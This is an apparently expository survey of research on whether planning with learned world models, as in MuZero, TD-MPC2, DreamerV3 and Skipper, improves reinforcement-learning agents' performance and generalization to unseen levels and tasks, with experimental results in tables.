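The one-step version has a small model that learns to predict only one step, so this version is close to an agent with no model. Using search for both purposes in training raises the median score by almost 44 points. Adding search at test time raises it by fewer than 10 more. Scores for individual tasks vary much more than you would expect from the medians.

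| Task | Learn+Data | Learn | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |

In six of the eight tasks, an agent that trained with search and then acted without it kept at least 87% of the full score. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go. The Go agent won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, when it searched at test time, but only 40% when it didn't. In Sokoban, which is commonly expected to require planning, the agent solved 85% of levels without search and 97% with it.

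The two uses of search in training also matter to different degrees in different tasks. The Sokoban agent learned nothing when search only gathered its data, and the Acrobot agent learned nothing when search only supplied its targets. The Acrobot failure was partly due to the model. When Hamrick and colleagues added a loss that trained the model to reconstruct observations, the same version of the agent began to earn reward.

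Training with a search limited to two steps still produced reasonably strong policy priors, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in those two games and in Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but made the Minipacman agent worse. The number of simulations mattered more than the depth, although too many reduced the final score in many tasks.

These results support the claim that planning during training produces a strong reactive policy, but they measure the benefit of search only in familiar situations.

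### Larger budgets and a perfect simulator

Search at test time might add little because its budget is too small or because the model is inaccurate. Hamrick and colleagues tested both explanations on the seven tasks other than Go, without training the agents further.

At the usual search budget, the full agents scored 7.4 points higher than agents that did not search, but a larger budget did not help in general. At 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget. With more simulations, scores improved slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban, fell on Minipacman, and showed no clear trend on the other four tasks.

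The experimenters then replaced the learned model with the environment's own simulator, which removed all prediction errors but left the policy prior and the value function unchanged. Scores now tended to rise with the number of simulations in every task except Hero, but the median gain over the usual agent was only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain was unfair, because the simulator gave the agent information it couldn't otherwise see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Other tasks had little room for improvement. The Sokoban agent, for instance, already solved 96% of levels without the simulator.

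Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, ran a similar test of the search budget with their own MuZero agents, which they trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move. Larger budgets at test time improved play in 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a game of five in a row, but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored close to the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the budget reached thousands of simulations. They analyzed one trained model per game, so some of the differences between games could be due to chance in a single training run. The improvement in Go, however, agrees with the earlier results of Schrittwieser and colleagues.

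### Breadth-first search and its collapse

A planner can also search without a policy prior. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before it goes any deeper. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with this search in their trained agents. Their version passed the highest value in each branch back up the tree, whereas MCTS passes back the average. It then chose the action with the highest value rather than the one with the most visits.

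Scores fell sharply with any amount of breadth-first search, whether the agent used the learned model or the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimated value. When the simulator supplies the next states, only errors in the value function can lead to a bad choice, yet the agent scored much lower than when it followed its policy prior. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function is probably less accurate after actions that the prior considers unlikely. The agent seldom took those actions in training, so it had little data to correct its estimates.

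Choosing the highest value makes such errors more harmful. Suppose five actions are equally good and each value estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.116 on average. The mean of the five has no bias, and its error has a standard deviation of only 0.045. If the errors are larger for unfamiliar actions, one of those actions will usually have the highest estimate, and the agent will choose it.

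MCTS should suffer more from the same problem as it becomes less constrained. In practice, it is constrained by averaging its values and by spending most of its simulations on actions that the prior favours. Breadth-first search changed both at once, so we can't tell from the collapse how much each one contributes.

### Minipacman agents in new mazes

To test generalization to new layouts, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on unseen mazes. A program generated the training mazes by carving random corridors and then removing some of the remaining walls. Some tests used new mazes from the same program, and others used the game's hand-designed standard maze to test agents on a different distribution.

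The standard maze was unfamiliar but not necessarily harder. It always began with one ghost, whereas the generated mazes began with two on average. Agents trained on the standard maze scored about 499 on it, while agents trained on an unlimited supply of generated mazes scored about 320 on generated mazes. The out-of-distribution test used only this one maze design, so it gives little evidence of how performance falls as mazes become more unusual.

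With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly on both kinds of maze, up to 125 simulations per move. Beyond that, scores dropped sharply. With the perfect simulator, the gains were larger, especially for agents that had seen few mazes in training, and scores did not start to fall until 3,125 simulations. Search can therefore make up for some unfamiliarity if the model is accurate. But even the best scores with the simulator stayed far below those of agents that had trained on the test mazes.

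The size of the search tree helps explain this plateau. Minipacman has five actions, which gives 3,905 possible sequences of one to five moves, so a search with 3,125 simulations can't quite cover them all. MCTS can look further ahead along some paths only by searching others less, and it chooses between them with a policy prior that may have learned from just five mazes. The maze measures 15 by 19 cells, and much of the food is too far away for the search to reach. MCTS can account for that food only through the value function, which learned from the same few mazes.

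Discounting does little to shrink the resulting errors. The lookahead bound from the previous section multiplies a value error by γᴴ, and these agents used a discount factor γ of 0.97, so after five moves the error is still 86% of its original size. Very large search budgets can even reduce performance, because the search then spreads to actions with low prior probability, where the value estimates are less accurate. Hamrick and colleagues regard the decline at 3,125 simulations as a milder form of the breadth-first collapse.

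More varied training had a larger effect than more search. In the runs with the simulator, the number of training mazes accounted for about three times as much of the variation in scores as the search budget did, although this ratio depends on the ranges the experimenters chose.

Hamrick and colleagues argue from these results that even with a perfect model, search needs guidance from a good value function or policy prior. The planning agent won't do well in a new situation unless these generalize to it, but if they do, the agent may not need the model, because it could act from the policy prior alone. They suggest that building the right assumptions about the world into policies may matter as much for generalization as learning better models.

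The puzzle is less severe when the value function and policy prior generalize only partly. Search with the simulator helped most for the agent trained on five mazes, whose prior was poor but still useful. The rules and the kind of reward also stayed the same across mazes, so the Minipacman experiment does not test a situation like the corridor with the moved reward, where a deep enough search succeeded despite outdated values. The experiment also covers only one small game. The next section turns to MuZero on Procgen, which has more varied levels.

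### What a value-equivalent model has to get right

The simulator helped more than the learned model in new mazes, which raises the question of what the learned model gets wrong. MuZero's loss leaves the model free to ignore whatever doesn't help it predict rewards, values and search policies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach a formal basis. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state:

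$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\left[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,\right]$$

The Bellman operator for a policy takes a function that assigns a number to each state and returns a new function of the same kind. Each state's new number is the expected reward of one step under the policy plus the expected discounted number of the next state. A learned model has its own version of the operator, which uses predicted rewards and transitions instead of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if the two operators give the same result for every policy and every function in those sets.

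A model with limited capacity can benefit from this freedom. It can ignore the colour of the maze walls, for example, if colour never affects a value. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models satisfy the definition. If the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model satisfies it.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, simplified the condition so that it depends only on a set of policies. A model satisfies it if each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the real environment. They proved that a model that satisfies the condition for every deterministic policy is sufficient for optimal planning, even if it ignores many aspects of the environment. If the set leaves out even one policy, the guarantee can fail, because the missing policy may be the best one. They also showed that, under mild assumptions,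 minimizing MuZero's loss minimizes an upper bound on how far a model is from satisfying the condition. But the training data come from the policies the agent has followed, which are a small part of the full set.

The corridor has five cells with two possible moves in each, so there are 32 deterministic policies. Suppose the model is value equivalent for only one of these, the policy that always goes right. It may then wrongly predict that a step left from cell 3 ends the episode with a reward of 1. The policy never steps left, so its values in the model are still correct. But a planner that compares both moves from cell 3 gives the left one a value of 1 and the right one 0.81. It steps left, arrives in cell 2 with no reward, returns to cell 3, and makes the same mistake again. With a policy prior that gave almost no weight to going left, the planner would probably never have simulated the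 false step.

A MuZero model may learn more about its environment than the loss requires. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined an agent on MountainCar, a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. The model's internal states recovered much of the structure of the true states, although some regions were stretched or compressed. When Hamrick and colleagues trained models to reconstruct observations, those models were slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of gains from search stayed the same, so the lack of an observation loss does not explain their main results.

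### Where the learned model is accurate

He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's models are value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness. Another 20 agents learned Breakout. For any sequence of h actions, the measure of error is the difference between the discounted rewards that the sequence really earns and those that the model predicts:

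$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;-\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}\,\hat r_{t+k}\;\right|$$

This sum has no value estimate at its end, so the measure isolates errors in the model. In Cart Pole, the agent earns a fixed reward on every step until the pole falls. A large error there mainly means the model is wrong about when, or whether, the pole will fall.

He and colleagues first tested how well the model evaluates the policy that gathered its training data, which is the easiest case. The errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon increased to the number of steps used in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for this policy.

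They then compared the model's errors on likely and unlikely behaviour. From each sampled state, they evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 sequences) and of four actions in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to carry out a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This trend held in all three environments and seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

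No sensible agent would choose many of those unlikely action sequences, so errors on them may not matter much. He and colleagues therefore ran another test using only policies that the agent had followed during training, pairing models and policies from various checkpoints. Models were most accurate for the policy from their own checkpoint. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout over five steps, but the general pattern appeared in all three environments when the horizon was extended to 50.

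This limits how much an agent can improve by searching. A planner can find a better policy only if its model gives that policy a higher value. If the model undervalues the policy because the agent has never tried it, a deeper search won't correct the mistake.

Guei and colleagues made some of these errors visible by training a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures of the game. In Go and Gomoku, the predicted positions matched the real ones fairly well even over long sequences of moves. In the Atari games, the predicted images stayed close to the real ones for five steps, the number used in training, and then deteriorated. Small moving objects, such as balls and ghosts, blurred or disappeared first.

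The final models also generally made larger errors on positions from the beginning of training, which the trained agent no longer reached, than on recent positions. These early positions resemble the dead end that an agent has stopped entering, so the result suggests that a model can be unreliable in states the agent visited long ago as well as in states it has never seen.

An inaccurate model can still support good decisions, because MCTS averages many predictions. In Go and Gomoku, Guei and colleagues found that overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, so the average over many steps was more accurate than a single prediction. This cancellation requires errors in both directions. In Pong, the values were consistently too high or too low, and averaging had no significant effect on them, although the errors stayed small enough not to hurt play. In an unfamiliar maze, if the learned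 model omits a wall, its value estimates for every path through that wall will be too high, and averaging over those paths would not remove the error.

### How the policy prior keeps the search on familiar ground

If the model is accurate mainly for the agent's usual behaviour, a search that stays close to that behaviour should work better than one that explores freely. To test this, He and colleagues ran MCTS with the learned policy prior and with a uniform prior, which favours no action. They replaced the value function with random simulated play inside the model, up to a fixed horizon, so the model was the only learned component in the search with a uniform prior. They then repeated the tests with the true model.

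Search with a uniform prior failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout with the learned model. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true model. Using the policy prior instead helped considerably. With enough simulations, the agents in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander then did better than the policy prior alone, though the improvement was small compared with the improvement with the true model. In Breakout, more simulations raised the score, but never above that of the policy prior alone.

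A policy prior normally speeds up search by directing it towards good actions, and this benefit should fade as the number of simulations grows. The gap between search with and without the prior shrank in most cases when the search used the true model. It persisted with the learned model, which suggests that the prior also had some other effect.

He and colleagues explain this by the way MuZero trains. The policy prior learns to match the actions that the search selects, and the agent takes those actions and gathers data about them. The model is therefore most accurate for actions to which the prior gives high probability. The pUCT rule multiplies its exploration term by the prior, which steers the simulations towards the same actions. In Cart Pole agents early in training, the paths that MCTS simulated under the policy prior had smaller value errors than those simulated under the uniform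 prior, which supports the explanation.

Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search used a perfect simulator, so its errors could come only from the value function, while the search by He and colleagues used a uniform prior and random play, which left the model as the only source of error. Both searches failed when they moved away from the agent's usual behaviour, so the policy prior seems to protect MuZero from errors in both the value function and the model.

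In an unfamiliar situation, that protection may also keep the search from ever simulating the right action, if the agent seldom took it in training. Weakening the prior would let the search consider that action, but the search would then also use the model's least reliable predictions. A MuZero agent in a new situation will therefore probably act much as its policy prior would, with corrections where the prior is only somewhat wrong. Neither experiment tested this directly, since He and colleagues kept their agents in the environments where they had trained.

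He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's success may owe less to planning than its design implies. Training a model could give the network a richer representation of values and policies, which would help even if the model were too inaccurate for planning far ahead. This explanation would fit the strong scores that Hamrick and colleagues' agents achieved without search.

### A large gain during training and a small one at the end

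The two studies seem to differ on how much search adds when the agent acts. He et al. found that throughout training, MuZero did substantially better with search than with its policy prior alone. Hamrick et al. found a small difference in most tasks at the end of training.

Timing explains at least part of the disagreement. The policy prior learns to imitate the search, so it lags behind it. Suppose that search adds 10 points to the prior's score, and that training then raises the prior to the new level. After ten rounds the agent has gained 100 points, but switching off the search at any moment lowers its score by only 10. If the prior eventually reaches the best possible policy, switching off the search doesn't lower the score at all. This kind of convergence is one explanation that He and colleagues offer for the earlier result. Search can therefore contribute a lot over the whole of training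 even if it adds little at the end, as the comparison between the five versions of MuZero also indicates.

He and colleagues point out that the gain they measured from search during training may come from the learned value function as well as from the model, because their agents used the full MuZero search, with learned values at the edge of the tree. In Breakout, search no longer beat the policy prior when random play replaced the value function. A large gain from search therefore doesn't prove that the model can be trusted many steps ahead.

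The studies also have no task in common. Hamrick and colleagues' median doesn't show the large gains in Acrobot and Go, and other tasks could have produced a different median. Separating the effect of timing from the effect of the tasks would require switching off the same agents' search at regular intervals throughout training, on all eleven tasks.

Search helps only slightly in new mazes, although it helps a lot early in training, when the agent's policy prior is also poor. One likely reason is that an agent in training keeps collecting data from the states it visits, so its model and values stay reasonably accurate around its current behaviour. An agent in a zero-shot test gets no such updates, so its model, values and prior may all be wrong at once.

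Both studies used agents trained on a single task, mostly in deterministic, fully visible environments. Neither shows how search would perform in an agent trained on many tasks, whose model would have seen much more varied behaviour. He and colleagues restrict their conclusions to MuZero's original loss, and expect that models trained to predict observations might generalize better when data are scarce.

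### The same mismatch in robot control

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found related problems in TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots, and in its successors. These agents use model-predictive control with a learned model, a value function and a policy network that proposes some of the action sequences. The studies provide evidence on why a value function fails outside the planner's usual behaviour, though none repeats the five-way comparison of MuZero.

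Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, trace the problem to a mismatch between the planner, which gathers the training data, and the policy network, which the value function learns to evaluate. Where the network would choose actions that the planner avoids, the agent collects no experience that could correct its value estimates for those actions. TD-MPC2's values were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% too high for a dog with 36 action dimensions, and 746% and 2,159% too high for two humanoid tasks with 61 action dimensions.

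A tiny environment with two end states illustrates the mechanism. The agent overrates one of them. When it starts on the left, one step of lookahead finds the better end, so it never visits the overrated one and never learns its true value. When it later starts on the right, it goes to the worse end because it still overrates it. A reactive agent that pursued the highest estimated value would have visited the overrated state early on and corrected its estimate. Planning during training can therefore preserve mistakes that show up only when the agent starts from an unusual place.

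Lin and colleagues' proposed remedy is to keep the policy network close to the actions the planner has taken. This improved on TD-MPC2 by large margins, particularly in the humanoid tasks. Like MuZero's policy prior, it reduces how often the agent relies on estimates for actions it has no data about.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) adds evidence on how planning contributes to training data. When TD-MPC2 trained without its planner, it predicted almost the same value for every episode, and that value was much too low. The agent had apparently never encountered the actions that lead to high returns. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search is valuable for gathering data. *Dream-MPC*'s own method, which improves action sequences by following gradients through the model, did at least slightly better than its policy network alone.

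*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) addresses the value errors during the search. Its planner keeps several value functions and lowers a plan's score when they disagree about its final state. The new agent combines this with two changes to training. Compared with Lin and colleagues' agent, it raised the average return from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task, though results varied widely between training runs. It did worse on other tasks, including a hard sitting task, where the average return fell from 821 to 635. The paper also cites a study by Palenicek and colleagues in which longer rollouts brought diminishing gains even with perfect dynamics, in line with the small benefit that MuZero got from a perfect simulator.

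Boyalakuntla and colleagues then tested both agents on a real robot arm that had to fit a wrench onto a nut. The agents had trained only in simulation, with one size of nut. The new agent succeeded more often on that size and on two sizes it had not seen. This suggests that how a planner trains and uses its value function affects how well it copes with new objects. The test doesn't compare planning with reacting, since both agents plan.

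## A planning agent and its model-free twin on unseen levels and unseen tasks

Testing whether planning helps in new situations requires a planning agent and a reactive one that are otherwise as similar as possible. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) made a model-free twin of MuZero by removing its search and most of its model. They then tested both agents on game levels and robot tasks that neither had trained on. MuZero did better on both, but most of its lead on new levels seems to come from learning a model rather than from planning with it.

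### How the twin works

The two agents shared their code, their network architecture and their way of reusing past experience. MuZero ran 50 simulations per move. The twin used Q-learning, a method that estimates the return Q(s,a) from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It normally took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, a rule known as ε-greedy. Training fitted each estimate to five real rewards plus the best estimate five steps later:

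$$Q_{\text{target}}(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^{i}\,r_{t+i}+\gamma^{5}\max_{a}Q(s_{t+5},a)$$

To keep the networks alike, Anand and colleagues split the model-free twin's Q-value into a predicted reward and a discounted value for what follows. The twin therefore still passes each action once through the part of the network that serves as MuZero's dynamics function. In this way it keeps one step of the model, much like the one-step version of MuZero that Hamrick and colleagues trained.

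The experimenters also built an intermediate agent that learned a five-step model, as MuZero does, but still chose its actions from the Q estimates. Any improvement over the model-free twin comes from learning the model, because the agent never plans with it.

### Sixteen games with new levels

Procgen is a suite of 16 Atari-style games, including a platform game, a maze and a space shooter. A program generates the map, terrain and background of every level, so the suite tests procedural generalization. Experimenters can choose between two difficulty settings and limit the number of levels an agent sees in training.

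Anand and colleagues trained each agent for 30 million frames on 500 levels of each game at the hard setting, then tested it on new levels without further training. They rescaled each game's scores so that 0 is a reference minimum and 1 is a reference maximum, then averaged across games. The table gives the median of three training runs (five for MuZero with and without reconstruction), with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. The next subsection explains the three additional losses.

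| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | 0.51 | 0.36 (0.35–0.37) |
| Twin with learned model | 0.60 | 0.45 (0.44–0.47) |
| Twin with learned model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 (0.45–0.54) |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 (0.48–0.55) |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 (0.54–0.75) |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 (0.61–0.65) |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 (0.57–0.64) |

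MuZero scored 0.14 higher than its model-free twin on new levels. Learning a model raised the twin's score by 0.09, so planning with the model accounts for only the remaining 0.05. That difference is small but fairly consistent, since MuZero's worst run slightly beat the best run of the twin with a model. When both agents also learned to reconstruct images, the difference between the medians shrank to 0.03, though MuZero's best run was far ahead of the twin.

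The size of MuZero's lead depends heavily on the baseline. PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, had scored only 0.22 in earlier work, even with 200 million frames of training. If Anand and colleagues had compared MuZero only with PPO, its lead would have been 0.28, twice its lead over the twin. MuZero also slightly exceeded the 0.485 scored by the best earlier method, a model-free algorithm designed for new levels and also trained on 200 million frames.

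MuZero, the planning agent, had a larger generalization gap than its twin (0.22 compared with 0.15), so the results do not show that it loses less on new levels. Its lead over the twin was 0.21 on the training levels and 0.14 on new ones, and it shrank in 10 of the 16 games. The twin's gap may be too small, however, because in five games the twin scored higher on new levels than on its training levels. This was clearest in Fruitbot, where it scored 0.69 on new levels and 0.56 on training levels. Random exploratory moves may have lowered its training scores.

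MuZero did better than its model-free twin on new levels in 14 games and tied in one. It did worse only in Fruitbot, where it scored 0.31. Anand and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate model whose errors compound during planning, because MuZero did much better in such games once it had learned to reconstruct images. Its Fruitbot score rose to 0.57, still below the twin's.

Both agents did much worse on new mazes, even though Maze is the game where you would most expect looking ahead to help. MuZero fell from 0.58 on the mazes it had trained on to −0.25 on new ones, and the twin fell from 0.26 to −0.41, where a negative score is below the reference minimum. As with the Minipacman agents, the search probably covered too little of each maze to make up for values learned in other mazes.

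### Losses that make the model predict what it will see

Anand and colleagues tried adding three self-supervised losses to MuZero's usual one. These take their training targets from the observations themselves.

The reconstruction loss trains a decoder to turn the model's internal states back into images. It penalizes both the average error over all pixels and the single largest error, so a decoder that draws the background well but misses a small enemy still incurs a large penalty.

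The contrastive loss trains the model to identify a future frame rather than generate it. The model predicts an internal vector for a later time step, given the actions in between, and must match this vector to the frame that actually followed, among other frames drawn from the training data. Suppose the prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true frame and 0.6 with one false frame. With the temperature of 0.1 used in the experiments, the model assigns the true frame a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. Training raises this probability.

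The self-predictive loss also compares a predicted vector with the vector of the frame that followed, but it only reduces the distance between them and uses no false frames.

The contrastive and self-predictive losses raised MuZero's score on new levels by 0.13 and 0.14, about as much as the difference between MuZero and its twin. With the contrastive loss, MuZero did as well after 10 million frames as it did without it after 30 million. Four games (Chaser, Climber, Jumper and Plunder) account for more than the entire net gain from the contrastive loss, while the score in Dodgeball fell from 0.77 to 0.29.

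To see what the losses changed, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on the internal state of an ordinary MuZero agent, without letting the decoder affect the agent. In Chaser, a game of pursuit through a maze, the state contained the precise position of the player's character at the current step, but no longer did after five predicted steps. When an agent was trained with reconstruction, its predicted state still contained the character's position. The researchers conclude that in varied environments it may be hard to learn even the task-relevant dynamics from rewards alone.

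This does not contradict the theory of value equivalence, which describes the model an agent needs but not which training signal will produce that model from limited data.

It is less clear that the losses helped by making planning more accurate. Reconstruction raised MuZero's score from 0.50 to 0.57, but it also raised the score of the twin with a model from 0.45 to 0.54, although that agent doesn't plan. Since the gain was at least as large without search, much of it probably comes from a better internal representation, which a reactive policy can use too.

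### Ten levels or an unlimited supply

Anand and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. The next table gives MuZero's scores in these runs.

| Training levels | MuZero, training levels | MuZero, new levels | With contrastive loss, new levels | With reconstruction, new levels | With self-predictive loss, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
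| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

When the number of training levels rose from 10 to 500, MuZero's training score hardly changed, but its score on new levels rose almost tenfold, a gain of 0.43. That gain is about three times the difference between MuZero and its model-free twin at 500 levels. With only ten training levels, MuZero mastered those levels but did very poorly on new ones, even though it searched before every move.

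The self-supervised losses made little difference with 10 levels but a large difference with 100 or more. Through these losses, the network can learn only about what appears in its data, so they may not help until the data has some variety. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single training run per agent, and the results for unlimited levels come from one or two runs per agent.

The experimenters don't report results for the twin trained on other numbers of levels, so we can't tell from their data whether planning matters more when training is narrow. It did for Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman agents when those agents searched with a perfect simulator.

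### Robot tasks with new rewards

Meta-World is a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. Its easiest test, ML-1, keeps the task the same and moves the goal. Both agents succeeded almost every time on all three ML-1 tasks, so the test was too easy to show a clear difference in their success rates, though MuZero learned somewhat faster and more steadily.

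Two harder tests, ML-10 and ML-45, require task generalization. The agents train on ten tasks in ML-10 and 45 in ML-45, then face tasks with reward functions they have not seen. The agents learned from camera images for 50 million frames, and the table shows how often they succeeded.

| Test | Condition | Twin | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10 | Training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| ML-10 | New tasks, zero-shot | 6.8% | 26.5% |
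| ML-10 | New tasks, after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 94.1% |
| ML-45 | Training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| ML-45 | New tasks, zero-shot | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| ML-45 | New tasks, after fine-tuning | 78.1% | 76.7% |

MuZero did better than the twin on both sets of new tasks, but it still failed on about three quarters of its attempts in ML-10 and more than four fifths in ML-45. In ML-10, its lead grew from 12 percentage points on the training tasks to 20 on the new ones, while in ML-45 it shrank from 21 to 7. These differences are based on few tasks and few runs. ML-45 leaves only five of the 50 tasks for testing, so solving one more of them would raise a score by 20 points. Each score is a median of three training runs, or two for MuZero in ML-10.

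The self-supervised losses did not help as they had on Procgen. With reconstruction, MuZero's zero-shot success rate was 25.0% in ML-10 and 18.5% in ML-45, about the same as without it. The contrastive loss lowered it to 17.0% and 12.5%, and the self-predictive loss to 17.8% and 16.0%.

Unlike the planner in the corridor, MuZero never received the new reward function. It had to work out the task from its last 15 images and a record of recent rewards. It then searched using a reward predictor trained on other tasks, so it may have pursued the wrong goal however far it looked ahead. We therefore cannot infer from its low scores how well MuZero would plan if it knew the new reward.

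Anand and colleagues offer four explanations for the weak transfer:

- The model learned from data that the agent gathered while pursuing its training tasks, so it may be inaccurate elsewhere. They suggest that a period of exploration before training on any task might help.
- Rewards and values from the training tasks shaped the model, so it may represent what mattered for those tasks too strongly. Value-equivalent models may suit new tasks poorly for this reason.
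- An agent that knows the dynamics must still discover the reward during fine-tuning. The exploration this takes may be a greater obstacle than the model.
- Fifteen frames of history may be too few to infer the task.

The results give some evidence that MuZero struggled on the new tasks more because it had to discover their rewards than because its model ignored features irrelevant to the old ones. If ignored features were the main problem, reconstruction should have reduced it, since that loss makes the model keep most of what is visible. But reconstruction did not raise zero-shot success in ML-10 and raised it by less than one point in ML-45. After 10 million frames of fine-tuning on the new tasks, MuZero succeeded 94% of the time in ML-10 and 77% in ML-45, so the network could evidently represent the right behaviour but needed experience of the new rewards to find it.

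Pre-training helped both agents learn the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch. MuZero learned them faster than the twin, but in ML-45 the difference was small and the twin finished slightly ahead.

### What counts as planning in this comparison

Anand and colleagues define planning broadly, as using the model for any combination of choosing actions, generating training data and building better losses. They exclude only model learning. They add that very shallow planning, even a single step, may be enough in their environments.

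The difference of 0.05 between MuZero and the twin with a model could therefore come from search on the new levels, from better training targets (including those from repeated searches on old data), or from different experience, since the twin gathered its own with the ε-greedy rule. The design can't separate these effects, and some could have offset others. Better training might have added more than 0.05, with search on the new levels reducing that gain, as it could in games where the model was poor.

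Running the trained MuZero agent on new levels with its search switched off would help show whether the benefit comes from planning during training or during deployment. If the score stayed at 0.50, the benefit would have come from planning during training, and the deployed agent could be reactive. Anand and colleagues do not report such a test.

Other experiments with MuZero make similar comparisons but lack either unseen levels or a variety of games. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the same network with and without search throughout training on Ms. Pacman. Search consistently raised its score, but they tested it on the game it had trained on. Hamrick and colleagues tested unseen mazes, where search with the learned model helped only slightly, but they used a single small game.

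### A reactive policy in worlds it has never seen

Dreamer gives a different kind of evidence because it plans during training and then acts without search. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version, DreamerV3, whose actor learns from simulated trajectories of up to 16 steps.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on all 16 Procgen games at hard difficulty, with 50 million frames and the same settings they used for the study's seven other groups of tasks. It outperformed a carefully tuned version of PPO, as well as PPG and Rainbow, two model-free algorithms that other researchers had tuned for such tasks.

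DreamerV3 trained on the unlimited set of levels, so there were no held-out levels on which to measure a generalization gap. It could not succeed by memorizing levels, but its training covered the full range that the generator produces. MuZero's gap fell from 0.22 with 500 levels to 0.03 with unlimited levels. We therefore can't tell from DreamerV3's score how well it would do after training on only 500 levels, or whether adding search would help.

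The Minecraft experiment supports a similar point in a harder setting. Every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and the player must find or make a series of other items before getting a diamond. DreamerV3 found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations. So a reactive policy can carry out a long sequence of dependent steps in a landscape it has never seen, if it has trained on enough similar ones. The model-free agents in the comparison got only as far as an iron pickaxe, but this doesn't show that planning during training caused the difference, because DreamerV3 also differs from them in its networks and in how it learns from images.

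To test what shapes DreamerV3's internal representation, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstructions from influencing it on 14 varied tasks. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This fits the results for MuZero's twin, which also benefited from learning to predict images, although it never planned with those predictions. DreamerV3's scores also rose steadily as its network grew from 12 million to 400 million parameters, in a test on one navigation task and on Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft.

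### A planner designed for generalization

MuZero searches over single moves, so its search reaches only a small part of a large environment. Zhao's thesis describes Skipper, a decision-time planner that searches over larger steps and was designed for new environments. A generative model proposes a few intermediate states, called checkpoints. The agent estimates how easily it can get from one checkpoint to another, which turns the task into a small graph. It plans a route through this graph, then treats each leg as a separate, simpler task, attending only to the parts of the environment that matter for that leg.

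In a maze, for instance, Skipper might plan to go from the start to a doorway, then to a junction, then to the exit. A search over single moves would need dozens of steps to cover the same distance. The shorter plan depends on fewer predictions that could be wrong, and a skill such as walking to a nearby doorway should carry over to a new maze more easily than the value of an entire route.

Zhao trained Skipper on generated grid worlds, 50 in the main experiment, and tested it on others. He concludes that the method is robust when the distribution of environments changes. Skipper combines search with two forms of abstraction, so a good result for the whole agent would not show that search alone accounts for the generalization.

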